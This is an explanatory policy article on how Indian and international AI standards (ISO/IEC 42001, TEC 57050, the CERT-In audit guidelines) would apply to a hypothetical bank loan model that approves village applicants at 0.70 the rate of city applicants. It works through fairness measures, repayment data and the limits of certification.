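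The bank's staff could use ISO/IEC TR 24368 to start a discussion about who might suffer if the model is wrong, including people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

Using ISO/IEC 23894, the bank could enter one of those concerns in a risk register as "the model rejects village applicants who would repay". It would then estimate how likely and how harmful this is, choose a remedy and name a manager to review it. The bank still decides how much of the risk it will accept.

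To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must assess how its AI systems affect people. It also needs an AI policy, records, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. It chooses which of the standard's controls to apply and gives reasons for leaving others out, so a buyer should ask to see the list of controls it chose as well as the certificate.

Two texts on bias are more relevant to the bank's problem. The first is ISO/IEC TR 24027, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has already drafted for India. The Bureau's *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TS 12791* (2025) would adopt the second, a specification on treating unwanted bias in systems that sort people into classes or predict a number, including loan scoring systems. The bank can use the international texts whatever their status in India.

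### The fairness standard from the telecom department

TEC, part of the Department of Telecommunications, introduced standard TEC 57050:2023 on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia (2024). The standard focused on telecom networks. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) gives the example of a future 6G network in which biased software allocates access unfairly by location or device type.

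The method also works outside telecoms. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, describe an open-source tool that applies the standard and test it on American criminal records. Agarwal works for the telecom department, so their account is well informed, though hardly that of an outside critic. They describe three steps:

1. **Rate the risk of bias.** A questionnaire covers seven areas: the data, the model, the software around it, the user interface, deployment, human oversight and the system as a whole. The tool rates each from very low to very high.
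2. **Choose the measures and limits.** These depend on the type of model and the sector, so a hospital and a recruiter can use different ones.
3. **Run the test.** The tool compares the groups, then combines the results into a Bias Index and a Fairness Score.

The developer can certify its own system or bring in an outside auditor. The tool works best on data in tables, so it suits loan applications. Prakash and colleagues plan versions for images and text.

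In the second step, the bank could choose a measure on which it already does well, or set the limit after seeing the result. A reviewer should ask for a dated record showing that the bank chose the measure and the limit before the test.

### What a ratio of 0.70 shows

The ratio is a form of the measure called disparate impact. Prakash and colleagues put the favoured group in the numerator, so their tool would give 600 ÷ 420, or 1.43, for the same approvals. A score of 1 means equal treatment whichever group is in the numerator. They also use the statistical parity difference, which subtracts one approval rate from the other. Here, 60% minus 42% is 18 percentage points, or 0.18.

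Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.64 to 0.76. If the bank had tested only 50 people from each group and approved 30 and 21, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the interval would be 0.47 to 1.04, which includes 1, the ratio for equal approval rates. The tool calculates these intervals, and a bank should always publish them with the ratio.

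American guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Indian banks do not have to use that limit, but it gives a sense of how large the gap is. The bank would have to approve 60 more village applicants to reach 0.8 without approving fewer from cities.

The ratio does not show why the gap exists. One possibility is that the two groups asked for different loans:

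| | City applicants | City approvals | Village applicants | Village approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 700 | 525 | 340 | 255 |
| Personal loans | 300 | 75 | 660 | 165 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 420 |

Here the bank approves 75% of home loans and 25% of personal loans in both groups. The whole gap exists because more villagers apply for personal loans, so retraining the model to ignore addresses would not reduce it. The bank might instead ask whether its rules for personal loans are too strict.

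Removing addresses can also fail to fix a model that really is biased. Prakash and colleagues warn that caste, region and economic background can act as proxies for bias in Indian data. A model that isn't given an applicant's village may learn much the same thing from the branch, the employer or the type of phone. A bank that doesn't record caste can't calculate the ratio for caste, and a good result for city and village applicants would reveal little about bias by caste.

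### What repayment data would add

A fair lender might still approve fewer people in one group if fewer of them could repay. To check this, the bank needs the equal opportunity difference, which compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay. Calculating it requires actual outcomes as well as the model's decisions.

There are two possible explanations for the 420 village approvals. One is that fewer village applicants than city applicants would repay a loan, perhaps after a bad harvest. The other is that just as many would repay, but the model fails to identify them.

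| | City | Village, fewer would repay | Village, as many would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 490 | 700 |
| Approved and repay | 560 | 392 | 392 |
| Approved and default | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Would repay but rejected | 140 | 98 | 308 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 56% |

The equal opportunity difference is zero if fewer villagers than city residents would repay their loans, but 0.24 if as many would. In the second case, the bank turns away 308 villagers who would have repaid, more than twice the number it turns away from the cities.

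The bank can't distinguish these situations from its ordinary records, which don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. In both, it makes 420 village loans and 28 go bad, a default rate of 6.7%, the same as in the cities. A manager could in good faith cite the equal default rates as evidence of fairness while the model rejected hundreds of people who would have repaid.

Credit bureau records can supply some of it, because some of those people will have borrowed elsewhere. But another lender approved them, so they are probably better risks than the rest. A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants. Of 100 such village borrowers, about 17 would repay if the first explanation were right and about 53 if the second were. The loans should be small, because the test would cost the bank money and leave some borrowers with debts they could not pay.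 Sampling only people just below the cut-off would do less harm but reveal less about other rejected applicants.

The remedy also depends on which explanation is correct. If the bank approved 60 more villagers at random to reach a ratio of 0.8, about 10 of them would repay under the first explanation and 32 under the second. A real bank would do better by picking the best of the rejected applicants, but forcing the ratio up is clearly a worse idea when the gap reflects people's ability to repay.

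Even then, the bank may need to change the loan itself. A smaller first loan, or repayments timed to the harvest, could let more villagers repay. The bank would not find these changes by using any of the fairness measures, because they apply only to the loan as it is.

### The trouble with a single score

The Fairness Score gives a board one convenient number, but it obscures the difference between these situations. The score measures how far a model's results are from those of a "fair" baseline model. With a baseline that treats both groups exactly alike on all five measures that Prakash and colleagues report, the bank would score 0.79 if fewer villagers would repay and 0.73 if the model were failing to identify good customers. A board could easily miss the 210 extra wrongful rejections behind that difference of 0.06.

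Which group goes on top matters almost as much. Putting village approvals on top raises the score in the first situation from 0.79 to 0.84, even though no decisions change.

The choice of baseline is a worse problem. If the bank used its current model as the baseline and tested an exact copy, the copy would get a perfect score of 1, however unfair the original was.

In the published test, Prakash and colleagues describe their baseline as closest to parity, but its parity difference is 0.187, against 0.106 for the model they trained to show racial bias. That model was also closer to equal treatment on the other four measures. The formula still gives it a Bias Index of about 0.20 because it differs from the baseline. The results do not show which groups the baseline figures compare, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Either way, a reviewer should ask for the separate measures and the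 baseline's own results before looking at the score.

### The IT ministry's guidelines

A committee that the IT ministry set up in July 2025 wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government published that November. The guidelines set out seven principles, including fairness. Under the guidelines, developers should test AI systems so that outcomes "do not discriminate against anyone", including people from marginalised communities. The guidelines do not define a test, so the bank could not use them to decide whether 0.70 is acceptable.

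The principles may look familiar to the bank because the committee adapted them from an August 2025 report by the Reserve Bank of India. AZB & Partners, which classes the report as guidance, says it makes 26 recommendations for using AI in finance and lists algorithmic bias as a risk.

Under the guidelines, firms should follow existing law, adopt voluntary frameworks, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. A bank could act on the last two straight away by publishing its approval rates and letting rejected applicants ask for a human review. The competition authority's March 2026 guidance note adds another voluntary step, disclosing AI's role in deciding who is eligible.

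The committee's later plans matter more for banks. It expects sector regulators to make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures. It also lists common standards as a medium-term goal and names BIS and TEC among the standards bodies. The Reserve Bank could therefore require a fairness test from lenders without waiting for a general AI law.

### CERT-In's audit guidelines

CERT-In issued its guidelines for AI security audits on 4 November 2026. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reported that organisations must classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The rating depends on factors including how independently the system makes decisions, how sensitive its data are, and whether anyone can reverse the harm it causes. A model that uses thousands of people's financial records to refuse loans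 without human review would probably not qualify as low risk.

The audit covers nine subjects, including data quality, privacy, explainability, and bias and fairness. An auditor could ask for the approval ratio when reviewing bias and fairness, though the guidelines, as reported, set no measure or limit. Firms must also be able to trace the data, settings and changes behind a model, which would help the bank find when a gap first appeared.

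Two of the duties concern security incidents. Firms must report these to CERT-In within six hours and keep audit logs for 180 days. If someone tampered with the training data to get false applications approved, the bank would have to report it. An approval gap caused by ordinary training data probably would not count as an incident, even if it harmed far more people.

It is unclear whether the bank has to follow the guidelines. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) noted that CERT-In gave no legal provision, starting date or consequence for ignoring them. But CERT-In also emphasised that the rules for high-risk and critical systems are not relaxed for small firms and startups, which sounds more like regulation than advice.

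CERT-In has legal powers it could use. Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* traces the agency's earlier audit guidelines to section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which lets it demand information from companies and give them directions. CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists "directions" under that section separately from the AI guidelines. Its directions of April 2022 already require companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days. A bank that ignored the new guidelines altogether could therefore breach the 2022 directions.

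### What a management certificate is worth

Critics say that management-system certificates attest to procedure, not outcomes. The bank's policy, for example, requires staff to test the loan model for bias every three months. They run the test, find a ratio of 0.70, and report it to a committee, which records its reasons for accepting the gap. The auditor finds the policy, the test, the minutes and a responsible manager, so the bank keeps its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Village applicants are no better off, and may be worse off if the bank shows the certificate to a journalist who asks about the gap.

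Defenders reply that a test of outcomes describes one model on one day. A bank may retrain its model next month, start lending in a new state, or buy data from a different supplier. A management system gives somebody the job of testing again and the authority to stop the model. Without such a system, the bank might never have calculated the ratio. They can also point out that no outcome test is generally accepted. If fewer villagers would repay, the bank passes the test for equal opportunity and fails the one for equal approval rates, and no certifier can settle which matters more.

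The defenders of certification are right that a single test is not enough, but that is a reason to have both certification and testing. A certified bank can also publish its approval rates, which would make its certificate more useful. CERT-In seems to agree, since it lists technical testing, monitoring, outside assurance and organisational accountability as parts of effective assurance.

There is very little evidence on what certification changes. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the decisions of certified and uncertified lenders, so neither side can show whether certification narrows an approval gap. Counting certificates would not show this either, and a simple comparison of the two groups of lenders could mislead because careful banks are more likely to seek certification.

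A useful study would compare similar certified and uncertified banks over time. Suppose the average ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.80 in two years at certified banks, and from 0.70 to 0.78 at uncertified ones. Certification would then account for at most 0.02 of the 0.10 improvement, and the rest would have come from something else, such as pressure from the regulator.

Until such evidence exists, anyone who receives a certificate from a lender or its software supplier should ask:

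- Does the certificate cover the loan model, or only another product such as a chatbot?
- Which controls did the firm leave out, and why?
- What were the approval rates for each group in the last test, and how many people did it cover?
- What does the firm know about applicants it rejected?
- Has a bad result ever made the firm change or withdraw a model?

The last question is probably the most revealing, because a firm with a working system should be able to describe at least one occasion when the system inconvenienced it.

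### The delayed paper on AI regulation

On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that the paper would focus on AI safety and deepfakes. Vaishnaw said it would form the basis for regulations, most of which industry would have to carry out, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026).

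Two weeks later the minister went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. This was a change from December 2025, when the government told Parliament that a single law for all sectors was not needed at that stage. Vaishnaw named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly but did not propose any duties for them.

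The 30 days ended on 7 November without a consultation paper. The paper was still unpublished on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Without a text, nobody outside the government can say whether the regulations will rely on standards. The minister, Vaishnaw, mentioned none in his reported remarks. He favours a "techno-legal approach", which in the 2025 guidelines means using technology to carry out policy, for example to authenticate content or reduce bias. Such rules would need agreed ways to check that the technology works, and standards are an obvious source of them. Vaishnaw also said that only companies on an approved list would be able to bid for government AI projects, and joining that list could require a certificate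 or a test.

If the government's rule cited ISO/IEC 42001, the bank would have to prove that it had a system for managing AI, and it could pass with a ratio of 0.70. If the rule cited the TEC standard, the bank would have to test the model, but the regulator would still need to choose the measure, the baseline and the limit.
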